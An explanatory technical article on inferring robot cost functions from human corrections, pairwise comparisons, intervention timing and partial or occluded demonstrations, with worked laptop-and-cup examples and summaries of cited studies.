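# Learning Reward and Cost Functions from Corrections, Comparisons and Partial Demonstrations

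## The problem and a running example

Learning a cost function from human feedback means working out what a person wants a planning system to optimise from partial hints, such as a push on a robot's arm, an edited plan, a choice between two plans, or a piece of a demonstration. A cost function gives each possible plan a number, and the system carries out the plan with the lowest number. Engineers usually write this function in advance, and they often get it wrong. For example, a robot arm might carry a mug too high above the table or swing a full cup over a laptop, and a person nearby would see the fault at once.

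Work on the problem comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Robotics uses a cost to be minimized instead. Cost is reward multiplied by −1, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains.

### Features, weights and the planner

A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of states that a plan passes through; for an arm, these are the positions of its joints from start to goal. Features are measured properties of a path, such as its length or how far the cup tilts. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, measure each feature at every state and add up the results, which gives one vector Φ(ξ) for the whole path ξ. A second vector, the weights w, sets how much each feature costs:

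cost(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The planner searches for the path with the lowest cost, and a controller then drives the motors to follow it. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains that with a common type of controller, the arm behaves like a spring. A person can push it aside, but it returns to the planned path when they let go. Because the push doesn't change the weights, the fault comes back and the person has to keep pushing.

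### Three paths past a laptop

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues asked people to correct a seven-jointed arm whose planned path ran over a laptop. We can work through a simplified version of that scene by hand, using made-up numbers. The robot can carry a cup along one of three paths, and it measures two features of each: its length and how much it exposes the laptop to a spill. The robot starts with weights (1, 0), so only length affects its choice. The person's true weights are (1, 2).

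| Path | Length | Exposure | Cost to the robot, w = (1, 0) | Cost to the person, w = (1, 2) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

The robot picks A. The person would like B better than A, and C best. Regret, in the last column, is the true cost of the path the robot chose minus the true cost of the best path. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) averages regret over every round of the robot's use, so mistakes made during learning count too. Nobody can calculate regret from the robot alone, because it depends on weights that only the person has. It is used in proofs and in experiments where the researcher sets the true weights.

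Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number k does not change the plan. Since (kw)·Φ(ξ) = k(w·Φ(ξ)), every path's cost is multiplied by k and the order of the paths stays the same. For example, weights of (1, 2), (10, 20) and (0.5, 1) all lead to C. With two features and a positive weight on length, the planner's choice therefore depends only on the ratio r = w₂/w₁. The planner chooses A when r is below 0.4, B when r is between 0.4 and 4/3, and C when r is above 4/3. A and B tie at r = 0.4, and B and C tie at r = 4/3.

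The robot starts at r = 0 and the person is at r = 2. The robot will behave well in this scene once it gets past r = 4/3, even if it doesn't reach 2.

### Why hand-set weights go wrong

An engineer who saw the table would simply increase the second weight. But real tasks have more features, no table, and paths nobody thought to list.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could work out how the reward function ranked a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway against one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine ranked the crash higher. All eight teams that described their design process wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. The flaw remained because the designers watched what the car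 did without checking how the function ranked trips the car did not take.

Experts make such mistakes in very small problems as well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 reinforcement-learning practitioners a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as much time as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The practitioners chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and 53% chose rewards for which the best policy did not do the task. They tended to reward each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. If the reward for not being thirsty is high enough, the agent will stand at the water and drink instead of going to the food.

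Putting more effort into tuning the weights helps only somewhat. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a simulated moon lander. Those who worked unaided made 50 adjustments on average, and the landers trained on their final weights reached the pad in 20% of attempts. A second group also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of landings. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their landers reached the pad in 63% of attempts. The size of that gap is very uncertain because one group had five people and the other had six, but the result suggests that the expert's comparisons helped.

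Having a language model write the reward does not solve the problem either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains a robot on it, and revises the code. In a simulated care task, a robot trained this way scratched a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward. At one point, though, it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The study's ratings of how natural the behaviour looked are weak evidence because they come from only two of its authors, but the force measurement does not depend on those ratings.

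Some of this evidence applies to planners better than the rest. In reinforcement learning, a reward function also has to make learning fast, and Booth and colleagues found, among other things, that designers overfit reward functions to a particular learning algorithm. This is less of a problem for a planner that searches over paths directly. The crash result applies fully to planners because it concerns only how a function ranks two trajectories.

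### Why full demonstrations are hard to give

The older alternative to setting the weights by hand is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers them from a person showing the robot the right path. In its basic form, it needs complete and nearly optimal demonstrations.

Complete demonstrations are hard to produce on a robot arm. Jain and colleagues worked with two robots, PR2 and Baxter, whose arms have seven joints each. The person demonstrating has to specify the configuration of the whole arm at every moment, not just the position of the hand, and keep it consistent from one moment to the next. Jain and colleagues compare this with a search engine, whose users would struggle to name the best web pages for a query but can easily click on a result that is better than the top one.

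They define an expert as someone who can demonstrate the optimal path, and a non-expert as someone who can only offer a path better than the robot's. A non-expert's preferences may be just as definite as an expert's. In the laptop scene, someone who wants C may manage to drag the arm only part of the way out, so the robot observes B.

### What each kind of feedback tells the learner

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options. The conclusions the learner can draw depend on that set. If the person never makes a mistake, each choice gives one or more inequalities on the weights, and in the laptop example each inequality bounds r.

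A demonstration is a complete trajectory that the person offers as the right way to do the task. The options are all the paths they could have shown, so the demonstrated path must cost no more than any of them. If the person demonstrates C, then r is at least 4/3, and the planner will choose correctly from then on.

A comparison is a statement that one of two trajectories is better, and it gives a single inequality. "B is better than A" implies that r is at least 0.4, which rules out the robot's starting weights but leaves open whether B or C is best. A comparison also gives no information about anything its two paths share. All three paths deliver the cup, so no choice among them can show how much delivering it matters.

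A correction is a change the person makes to what the robot did or planned. What the robot learns from it depends heavily on how the robot interprets it. Suppose the person pushes the arm from A to B. If the robot treats the push as an improvement, it learns the same limit as from the comparison, r ≥ 0.4, which still allows the true value of 2. If it treats the push as a demonstration, it also infers that B is at least as good as C, which puts r between 0.4 and 4/3. That range excludes the true value, and the robot would settle permanently on B. Jeon and colleagues also describe an intermediate interpretation, in which the push is the best of all the pushes the person could have made at that moment. This suits a careful person with good control of the arm. The improvement interpretation assumes less, and it seems the safer default for someone struggling to control seven joints.

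A partial demonstration is part of a correct trajectory: a segment, a few waypoints, or a path partly hidden from view. It is evidence about the part it covers, and the learner has to consider how the rest might have gone. If B and C left the shelf in the same direction, and the person guided the arm only through that first stretch, the learner could rule out A but would not know whether the person meant B or C. Partial demonstrations and corrections can overlap. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes earlier work in which a person adjusts a few keyframes of the robot's own path, and the robot passes through the adjusted frames the next time. Each adjustment is a correction, but the robot then treats the result much like a demonstration.

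Bajcsy's lecture *Sources of human feedback* lists other sources, including spoken instructions, switching the robot off, and the state in which people have left a room. Researchers are still adding more, as in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026).

### People who are mostly right

Strict inequalities break easily. If the person prefers C to B on Monday and, in a hurry, B to C on Tuesday, the only ratio left is the exact tie at 4/3. Most methods therefore allow for mistakes. The usual way is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose lower-cost options more often. Jeon and colleagues write it in terms of reward; with the sign changed, the probability that a person with weights w picks path ξ from a set of options S is

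P(ξ | w, S) = exp(−β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β w·Φ(ξ′)), with the sum running over every ξ′ in S.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the lower-cost option. At β = 0, they choose at random. As β approaches infinity, their probability of error approaches zero, and the model reduces to the strict inequalities.

With the person's true weights and β = 1, the model gives a 69% chance of preferring B to A, whose costs differ by 0.8, and a 55% chance of preferring C to B, whose costs differ by 0.2. At β = 5, these chances rise to 98% and 73%. The model's main attraction is that it makes mistakes more likely when the costs are closer.

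The probability of a choice depends on which options are available, because the denominator sums over all of them. At β = 1, the person picks B with probability 0.69 when choosing between A and B, but with probability 0.37 when C is also available. In a comparison, the designer knows the options because they are shown on the screen. For a push or a demonstration, the designer has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong inferences.

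The weights and β appear only as a product, so weights (1, 2) with β = 2 give exactly the same probabilities as weights (2, 4) with β = 1. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares strongly or chooses carefully. Designers usually set β to a constant or hold the weights to a standard length. Which one they fix does not change the robot's plan, but it can change how confident the robot is in that plan.

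The model does not account for consistent error, so it cannot distinguish someone who always underestimates how far a spill would spread from someone who does not much mind wetting the laptop.

### Choices for the designer

The designer has to decide what the feedback means before learning starts, because the same push from A to B can rule out the true weights under one interpretation and keep them under another. The update rule should match the chosen interpretation. Maximum-margin planning is for paths the person intends as the best, coactive learning is for paths intended only as better, and gradient-based preference learning fits the weights to the person's choices using the noisily rational formula.

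Somebody then has to check the result, and the scene in which the person gave the feedback is a poor place to do it. Weights of (1, 1.5) and (1, 2) both select C there. Suppose that in another room, one path over the laptop has length 1.0 and exposure 0.5, and a path around it has length 1.85 and no exposure. Using (1, 1.5) selects the path over the laptop, but the person would have gone around.

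## Turning a correction into a comparison

When a person pushes a robot's arm, the sensors record a force at one moment, but the learner compares the features of two whole paths: the path the robot planned, ξ_r, and the path the person would have preferred, ξ_h. Most update rules move the weights along the feature difference, Φ(ξ_r) − Φ(ξ_h). The robot already has ξ_r but has to construct ξ_h, most of which consists of positions where the person never pushed the arm.

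Jeon and colleagues call the rule for this step a grounding. It maps what the person did to a trajectory whose cost the robot can calculate. Different groundings can turn the same push into different comparisons.

A small example shows the differences. Suppose an arm carries a cup in a straight line through seven waypoints, which are recorded positions along the path. We write each waypoint as its sideways distance from that line in centimetres, so the plan is 0 0 0 0 0 0 0. A laptop sits beside the middle of the path, and the person pushes the fourth waypoint 3 cm away from the laptop.

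### Applying the push once

The simplest construction adds the push to the robot's action at that moment and leaves the later planned actions unchanged. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* gives it as an example before presenting a more general method. If each action is a small displacement, the new path is 0 0 0 3 3 3 3. The arm stays 3 cm off its planned path and misses its goal by that distance.

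This assumes that the robot's later movements were right even though they now start from a different place. That might be acceptable for wiping a table, but not for putting a cup on a narrow shelf.

### Spreading the push along the path

Losey and colleagues bend the whole path instead:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_r is the planned path, a list of waypoints. U_h is a list of the same length, with the push at the current moment and zeros elsewhere. The positive number μ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the path. The matrix A defines the size of a change to a path, and its inverse, A⁻¹, determines the shape of the bend.

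In their experiments, Losey and colleagues used a matrix called the velocity norm. In its simplest form, it has 2 along the diagonal, −1 directly beside the diagonal, and 0 elsewhere. With this matrix, the size of a change is the sum of the squared steps between neighbouring shifts. If only the fourth waypoint moves, the shifts are 0 0 0 3 0 0 0, with two steps of 3 cm and a size of 3² + 3² = 18. If nearby waypoints also move, the shifts are 0 1 2 3 2 1 0, with six steps of 1 cm and a size of 6. The −1 entries reduce the size when neighbouring waypoints move in the same direction.

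Each row of A links a waypoint only to its neighbors, but A⁻¹ links every waypoint to every other. In the example, the two ends stay in place and five waypoints can move. With μ = 2 and a push of strength 1 on the middle waypoint, U_h is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and μA⁻¹U_h is (1, 2, 3, 2, 1) cm. If A were the identity matrix, the same push would move the middle waypoint by 2 cm and not move the others.

The formula assumes that the start and the goal were right, and that the person wants the rest of the path to follow the pushed point smoothly. The robot updates its weights later, when it compares ξ_h with ξ_r, which it can do while the arm is still moving.

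The method comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017), where the robot changed its path but did not learn a cost function. The robot deforms a limited stretch of the path ahead, then rejoins its original path. Losey and O'Malley kept the position and velocity unchanged at both ends of this stretch so that the person would feel no sudden jump in force. Among the shapes that satisfy this, they chose one with low jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which human reaching movements come close to minimizing.

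Losey and O'Malley also had to guess what the person would do next. They assumed the current force would continue for the whole stretch, so every value in their list of forces is the same. Losey and colleagues later used the same general formula but made a different assumption about the person, with a single force value followed by zeros.

The value of μ is a design choice too. When μ is large, a light touch or an accidental bump moves the path a long way, and when it is close to zero, the person can hardly change the path. A larger bend usually produces a larger feature difference, so μ also affects how much the robot learns from each push.

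People often need several pushes to correct a robot, and a comparison built from only one of them can be misleading. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. The person can hold only one arm at a time, and when they push it away from an obstacle, the arms move closer together and squeeze the bag. A robot that interprets this push in isolation will infer that the person wants the bag squeezed. The method therefore applies each new push to the path that earlier pushes have bent, then evaluates the whole sequence together.

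### Moving a waypoint or choosing from a list

Jain and colleagues built three interfaces that let a user show a robot a better path. In one, the user sees a ranked list of paths on a screen and picks one that is better than the top one. In another, the motors cancel the arm's weight, and the user moves the arm by hand to correct a single waypoint. In the third, the user edits a waypoint on a screen.

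The list requires no guess about the untouched part, because the user can see both paths in full. If they pick B over A in the laptop scene, the robot gets an ordinary comparison. But the list helps only if it contains a better path and the user finds it. The robot in that scene ranks paths by length alone, so it would put C last. The order hardly matters with three paths, but with hundreds the user might never reach C.

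*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study with five users, found that re-ranking was popular for easier tasks and moving the arm by hand for harder ones. Five users are too few to be sure, but the pattern is plausible because the robot's own suggestions are most likely to be bad on hard tasks.

When a person moves one waypoint, the robot has to work out the rest of the corrected path. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) points out that Jain and colleagues replace only that waypoint and keep the others, which gives 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 in our example. Zhang and Dragan think this can make sense for a path with a few waypoints far apart. On a smooth path with many waypoints, though, the arm would jerk out to the new position and back.

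The result may be worse than the original path by the person's own standards. Suppose each centimetre of extra distance from the laptop, summed over the waypoints, adds 1 to the person's reward, and roughness subtracts 0.25 times the sum of squared steps. The spike adds 3 and subtracts 4.5, so the person would rather keep the old path, while the smooth bend adds 9 and subtracts only 1.5. A robot that recorded the spike as preferred to the old path would be wrong, and would learn that the person likes jerky movements.

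### How far to extrapolate

Zhang and Dragan look for the smallest change to the planned path that passes through the corrected waypoint and keeps the same start and goal:

minimize ½(ξ_h − ξ_r)ᵀA(ξ_h − ξ_r)

The solution is again the old path plus A⁻¹ times a list of numbers. This time the list is nonzero only at the corrected waypoint and the two ends, and the robot solves for those values. It doesn't need μ, because the person has shown exactly how far the waypoint should move.

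If A is the identity matrix, only the corrected waypoint moves. With the velocity norm, the path bends smoothly. Zhang and Dragan also consider a Gaussian version, in which the entries of A⁻¹ are proportional to exp(−(i − j)²/2σ²) for waypoints i and j. A larger σ spreads the change over more of the path.

| How the robot builds ξ_h | Shifts in the example, in cm | Assumption about the untouched part |
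|---|---|---|
| Adds the push once, then keeps the planned actions | 0 0 0 3 3 3 3 | The later movements were right, wherever they now lead |
| Changes one waypoint | 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 | Every other position was right |
| Spreads the change with the velocity norm | 0 1 2 3 2 1 0 | The ends were right, and the rest should follow smoothly |
| Uses the path picked from a list | Whatever the picked path contains | None, if the person looked at both paths in full |

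How widely to spread a correction depends on the scene. Zhang and Dragan simulated rooms with different numbers of objects, some that the robot should avoid and some that it should stay near, and generated 25 rooms for each combination of object types and number of objects per type. Spreading the correction widely led to lower costs over time in simple rooms, but narrow changes worked better in cluttered ones. A wide bend away from one object may also carry the path towards another, and the robot then changes the weight of an object the person wasn't thinking about. The velocity norm did somewhat better than changing one waypoint, except in rooms with both heavy clutter and many types of object.

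They then tested these two options with 26 people, who taught a seven-jointed arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. Each person used both options and could give up to five corrections with each. The velocity norm produced paths with lower true cost, and the difference was clear in one of the two test scenes but marginal in the other. Participants also rated its corrected paths as closer to what they had in mind, and their ratings of how much they had to keep correcting the robot differed significantly between the two options.

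People who chose which waypoint to correct ended up with better-performing robots than people who were told to correct the waypoint that was furthest off. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), so it is a tentative reason to let people choose.

The researchers could measure true cost because they had shown everyone the best path and asked them to reproduce it. People with preferences of their own may have a vaguer idea of the whole path. That best path also came from a trajectory optimizer, which tends to produce smooth motion, so it could have favoured the smooth construction. The velocity norm still seems the better default for smooth paths in open space. In a crowded room, it would be safer to use a narrower bend or show the person the completed path before learning from it.

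### When people step in

The timing of a correction is also informative. If a robot arm has been moving well for five seconds and the person grabs it in the sixth, the learner has some evidence about what changed.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people would intervene. It used seven properties of the robot's motion, including the distance left to the goal, how directly the arm was heading there, and how easily an onlooker could tell where it was going. They then applied the model in reverse. For each possible goal g, it gives the probability that someone with that goal would have intervened at the observed time t_c. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

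P(g | t_c, ξ) ∝ P(t_c | g, ξ)

Timing improved the robot's early guess about the goal, when the robot otherwise knew only where the person had grabbed the gripper and which way they had started to move it. Timing added little to a more precise estimate based on where the person let go, which already shows fairly well where they wanted the gripper to be.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, two of the same researchers used timing to create comparisons. They took 876 corrections from a dataset of 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. From each correction, they built pairs of states or path segments in which one should have a higher value than the other, where value works like negative cost.

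Some pairs consist of the corrected motion after the intervention and the motion the robot had planned for the same stretch. At the trajectory level, the corrected motion should have a higher average value. At the timestep level, the researchers matched the two motions at 30 points and required the corrected one to be better at every point.

Other pairs come from before the intervention, when the person was only watching. The "monotonic decrease" hypothesis is that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment should have a higher value than the next. The "peak and drop" hypothesis is that the robot may do well at first, so value rises to a peak and then falls until the intervention. The peak isn't observed, so the algorithm alternates between estimating when it occurred and refitting the value function. The researchers tried both hypotheses with comparisons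 between neighbouring moments only and with comparisons between moments any distance apart.

Two tasks tested the learned values. In goal inference, the model assigned probabilities to a grid of possible goals, and the score measured how far these were from a target distribution centred on the true goal, with 0 for a perfect match. In correction forecasting, a second model used recent values to predict how many seconds remained before the person intervened. Lower scores are better on both tasks.

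| Source of the pairs | Goal inference, linear value | Goal inference, neural network | Forecasting error in seconds, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| After: whole trajectory | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| After: 30 matched points | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Before: steady decrease, neighbouring moments | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Before: steady decrease, all pairs | 2.043 | 0.216 | 1.140 |
| Before: peak and drop, neighbouring moments | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.109 |
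| Before: peak and drop, all pairs | 2.884 | 0.500 | 1.204 |

These figures come from model selection, and the forecasting column uses the best of three training settings. Pairs from after the intervention gave the best goal inference when the comparison was point by point, while pairs from before the intervention gave the best forecasts. Steady decrease did better than peak and drop on both tasks, even though peak and drop seems to describe a robot that starts well and then goes wrong more naturally.

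The researchers then combined the two strongest sources, keeping a separate value function for each. The combination had the best average score for goal inference, but it was not significantly better than the matched points or the steady decrease. For forecasting, it had the second-best average, slightly behind the steady decrease alone. The main benefit is therefore that one system does well on both tasks. Its scores also held up on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

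As a check, the researchers shuffled the order of the values before forecasting. Errors rose significantly for five of the six final models, which suggests that the forecasts depended on how the values changed over time. The exception was the model trained on matched points from after the intervention.

The scores are limited evidence for several reasons. Training adjusted the value functions to recover the true goals, so a good score shows that a set of pairs is useful for finding goals, not that people's opinion of the robot declined in the assumed way. No robot used the learned values to plan. The linear value functions, the closest match to the cost w·Φ, also did far worse at goal inference than the neural networks, so a designer who uses a weighted sum of features should not expect the same benefit from timing.

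### Whether silence means approval

A push is evidence that the robot was doing something wrong, and the absence of a push can be treated as weak evidence that it was doing well. Jeon and colleagues formalize this for the off switch. Someone who leaves the robot running has chosen its planned path over one on which it stops and stays where it is. This choice implies only that the planned path is at least as good as stopping.

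The same reasoning is much riskier for pushes. If the robot treats doing nothing as a push of zero, it will infer that its planned path is at least as good as any path the person could have pushed it into. Suppose the robot in the laptop scene takes B, and the person could have moved it to A or C but does nothing. The robot would conclude that B is the best path, the same mistake as treating a push to B as a demonstration. That again limits r, the weight on exposure divided by the weight on length, to values below the true value of 2, so the robot would rule out the person's real preferences because they let a small fault pass.

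*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer et al., 2022) uses both interventions and non-interventions as evidence. Wang and colleagues describe this approach as treating the moment of intervention as the threshold where behaviour stops being acceptable. Silence then means that the behaviour was good enough. If the person tolerates up to 0.5 of extra cost, and we hold the weight on length at 1, silence about B implies only that r is at most 3, which does not rule out the true value.

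MILE, a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) whose name stands for model-based intervention learning, gives a probability of intervening. It assumes that the person has a preferred way to act and a mental model of what the robot will do. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* adapts the formula to value functions. Written in terms of cost, it is

P(intervene) = F((C_r − C_h − c) / σ)

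C_r is the cost the person expects from the robot, C_h is the cost of what they would prefer, and c is the extra cost they will tolerate. σ sets how noisy the decision is. F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the gap between C_r and C_h is c.

With c and σ both set to 0.5 for illustration, the person in the laptop scene would intervene 84% of the time on A, 27% on B and 16% on C. Silence is therefore about five times as likely on C as on A, but it barely distinguishes C from B.

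The adapted version of MILE did significantly worse than the combined timing method on both tasks. This is weak evidence against MILE itself, because MILE learns policies, not value functions. The adaptation also defines C_h as the cost the person assigns to the state the robot has reached, so all else equal, a better state makes an intervention more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the original idea.

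The formula also assumes that the person is watching. If they look away 30% of the time, the chance of silence on A rises from 16% to 41%, and silence is then only about twice as likely on C as on A. A robot that ignores this will become too confident when nobody is supervising it. Silence alone cannot show whether the person approved, put up with the fault or looked away, so the designer needs separate evidence about attention and tolerance.

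The timing results are another reason for caution. The best forecasts assumed that the robot's behaviour was already getting worse while the person stayed silent. If that is right, the last few silent moments before a push are poor examples of approved behaviour. But every run in the analysis ended in a correction, so the data cannot show what silence means over a whole task.

Interventions can also mislead. In earlier experiments, Wang and colleagues found that people intervened sooner when a robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it unnecessarily.

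## Learning from incomplete demonstrations

A person who guides a robot through part of a task may intend that part to be exactly right, whereas a push seldom is. But the cost w·Φ(ξ) is defined over a whole path ξ, and the robot has seen only part of one.

In the laptop scene, the fragment is the first stretch away from the shelf, which fits B and C but not A. The robot still has weights (1, 0), and the person still wants C.

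### Letting the planner fill the gap

The robot can use its planner to find the lowest-cost path that contains the fragment, then learn from that path as if the person had shown all of it. This is convenient because the robot already has a planner and can then use any method for learning from complete demonstrations.

The problem is that the planner uses the current weights to complete the fragment. At (1, 0), only length counts, so it completes the fragment as B. The feature difference between the robot's own path, A, and B is (−0.2, +0.5). Adding this to the weights gives (0.8, 0.5), and the robot now picks B. If the person repeats the fragment, the planner completes it as B again and the feature difference is zero. The robot then stops learning, having treated its own guess as the person's demonstration. If the person had finished the demonstration along C, the same update rule would have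 given (0.4, 0.8), and the robot would have picked C.

Repeating the fragment a hundred times would not help, since each copy would get the same completion. Filling the gap this way seems reasonable only when the weights are already nearly right or the gap is so short that every plausible completion has similar features.

### Summing over every path that fits

The alternative is to keep all the completions. The noisily rational model gives each path in the set S a probability, and the probability of a fragment is the total for the paths that fit it. If F is the set of those paths,

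P(fragment | w) = Σ exp(−β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β w·Φ(ξ′)), with ξ running over F and ξ′ over S.

To learn, the robot changes the weights in the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The logarithm is the log of the top sum minus the log of the bottom sum. Differentiating exp(−β w·Φ(ξ)) with respect to w multiplies it by −βΦ(ξ), so differentiating the log of either sum gives −β times an average of the features, in which likelier paths count for more. Subtracting one from the other gives

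gradient = β × (expected features over all paths − expected features over the paths that fit).

At weights (1, 0) and β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, so the fragment has probability 0.58. The expected features are (1.21, 0.44) over all three paths and (1.36, 0.18) over B and C. The gradient is therefore about (−0.15, +0.26), and one step of size 1 gives weights of about (0.85, 0.26). The ratio r is then 0.31, which is below 0.4, so the robot still picks A.

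| What the robot learns from | Change in weights | New weights | Path it then picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's completion, B | (−0.2, +0.5) | (0.8, 0.5) | B |
| Every path that fits, B and C | (−0.15, +0.26) | (0.85, 0.26) | A |
| All of C, for comparison | (−0.6, +0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) | C |

Summing is slower here, but it doesn't get stuck. If we repeat the step, the robot picks B after the second update and C after the fourth. From the start, C makes up 40% of the average over fitting paths, so the robot never discards it.

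We should be careful about crediting the fragment with that result, though, because it never distinguished B from C. The robot settles on C because the weights that make A very unlikely penalise exposure heavily, which also favours C over B. Someone who wanted B could have given the same fragment and would have ended up with C. The updates also have no natural stopping point. By the tenth, the weight on length is negative, so the robot would prefer longer paths. A prior, which is a probability distribution over weights that the designer chose beforehand, prevents this by pulling the weights back towards plausible values.

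The current weights still influence the sum because they determine how much each completion counts. With β = 10 at the starting weights, B would make up 98% of the average, so summing would be almost the same as letting the planner choose the completion.

### When something blocks the view

Robots that learn by watching people often lose sight of part of the task. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early method that counted features only in the states the robot could see. This avoids guessing about the hidden part, but that part may contain the most important choice. In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi (2021) recorded a person sorting onions while other people walked past the camera. In one blocked frame, the person could have been putting the onion back on the conveyor or dropping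 it in the bin for blemished ones. Sometimes only one aspect of each action is hidden, such as the force used to pick ripe and unripe fruit (*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

In *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, Bogert, Lin and colleagues filled in the hidden part with an average. Expectation-maximization alternates between two steps. As *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) explains, the expectation step averages the features over the possible completions, given what the robot saw and the current weights. The maximization step then refits the weights to that average. In the laptop example, this would mean averaging over B and C, finding weights whose expected features match the average, and repeating. The goal is the same as with the gradient above, which is zero when the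 two sets of expected features agree.

Suresh and Doshi followed the gradient of the summed probability directly and added a prior. Their version assigns probabilities to individual actions rather than whole paths, and it allows for camera errors. The sum can have a very large number of terms. The onion task has 144 states and five actions, so four hidden steps could in principle hold about 270 billion combinations. Most of these are impossible, and the algorithm discards them by searching forwards from the last observation before the gap and backwards from the first observation after it.

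They compared summing with expectation-maximization, which they extended to handle camera errors too. In a simulated task, a drone watched a fugitive cross a small grid with 10% to 40% of the path hidden. Summing gave lower error than expectation-maximization, and its error grew more slowly as more of the path was hidden.

In the onion-sorting experiment, both methods learned from 12 recordings with an average of four blocked states each, and a robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions using each result. The arm put 25 onions in the bin with the summed probability, 23 of them blemished, and 26 with expectation-maximization, 16 of them blemished. Each method had one run, and the counts imply 30 blemished onions in the first and 25 in the second. Correcting for that difference would raise the blemished share of the second bin from 62% to about 71%, still well below the first bin's 92%. Both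 methods average over completions, so the result does not show how either would compare with the planner's single best guess.

### A few waypoints

A keyframe is a waypoint that the person records on purpose. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012), 34 people without robotics experience taught a humanoid robot by moving its arm. In one condition the robot recorded the whole movement, and in another it recorded a position only when the person said "Record frame". People gave about seven keyframes per demonstration.

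For tasks with a physical goal, such as closing a box, 16 people taught the robot successfully with full trajectories and 9 with keyframes. People often forgot the keyframes that would take the arm around an obstacle, and added them only after watching the robot hit it. For gestures such as a salute, two animation experts rated the keyframe versions closer to perfect, partly because it is hard to move a seven-jointed arm smoothly. The robot joined the keyframes with smooth curves and did not learn a cost function, so the study is mainly evidence about the kind of demonstrations people give.

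A partial demonstration can leave out the part that would reveal the person's preferences. Suppose the person in the laptop scene records only the start and the goal. All three paths fit and the two sets of expected features are identical, so a robot that sums over completions correctly learns nothing. A robot that uses its planner to fill the gap gets path A. If it stores A as a demonstration, it will conclude that r is at most 0.4 and rule out the person's real preferences, only because the person forgot to mention the laptop.

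Some participants also edited keyframes that the researchers had prepared, which nearly completed the task. This method had the highest success rate, 14 of 22. Participants did it last, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result fits the idea that people find it easier to improve a path than to produce one.

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, learned a cost function from keyframes without first completing the demonstration. Their algorithm plans a whole path with the current weights and measures how far it passes from each keyframe. It then calculates how the path would shift if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to bring the path closer to the keyframes. The keyframes are the only data, so the robot never learns from a bad guess about the gaps between them. The algorithm also learns how to stretch the person's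 timing, because a robot with weak motors may not be able to keep up.

One test used a simulated arm with two joints and keyframes from a path that was optimal for known weights. The algorithm had to find four weights and one timing parameter. It recovered all five with four or eight keyframes, but with three or fewer it found a path through the keyframes and the wrong parameters. Recovering five unknowns requires at least five numbers, but three keyframes were not enough even though they supply six (two joint angles each).

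The wrong parameters did little harm in this case. From a new starting position, the arm finished 0.006 from its goal after learning from one keyframe and 0.004 after learning from eight, because the features already measured distance to the goal. Jin and colleagues then replaced the weighted features with a neural network that had no information about the goal. The arm finished 1.375 from the goal with five keyframes near the beginning of the movement and 0.446 away with five that included the goal, so the placement of the keyframes mattered more than their number.

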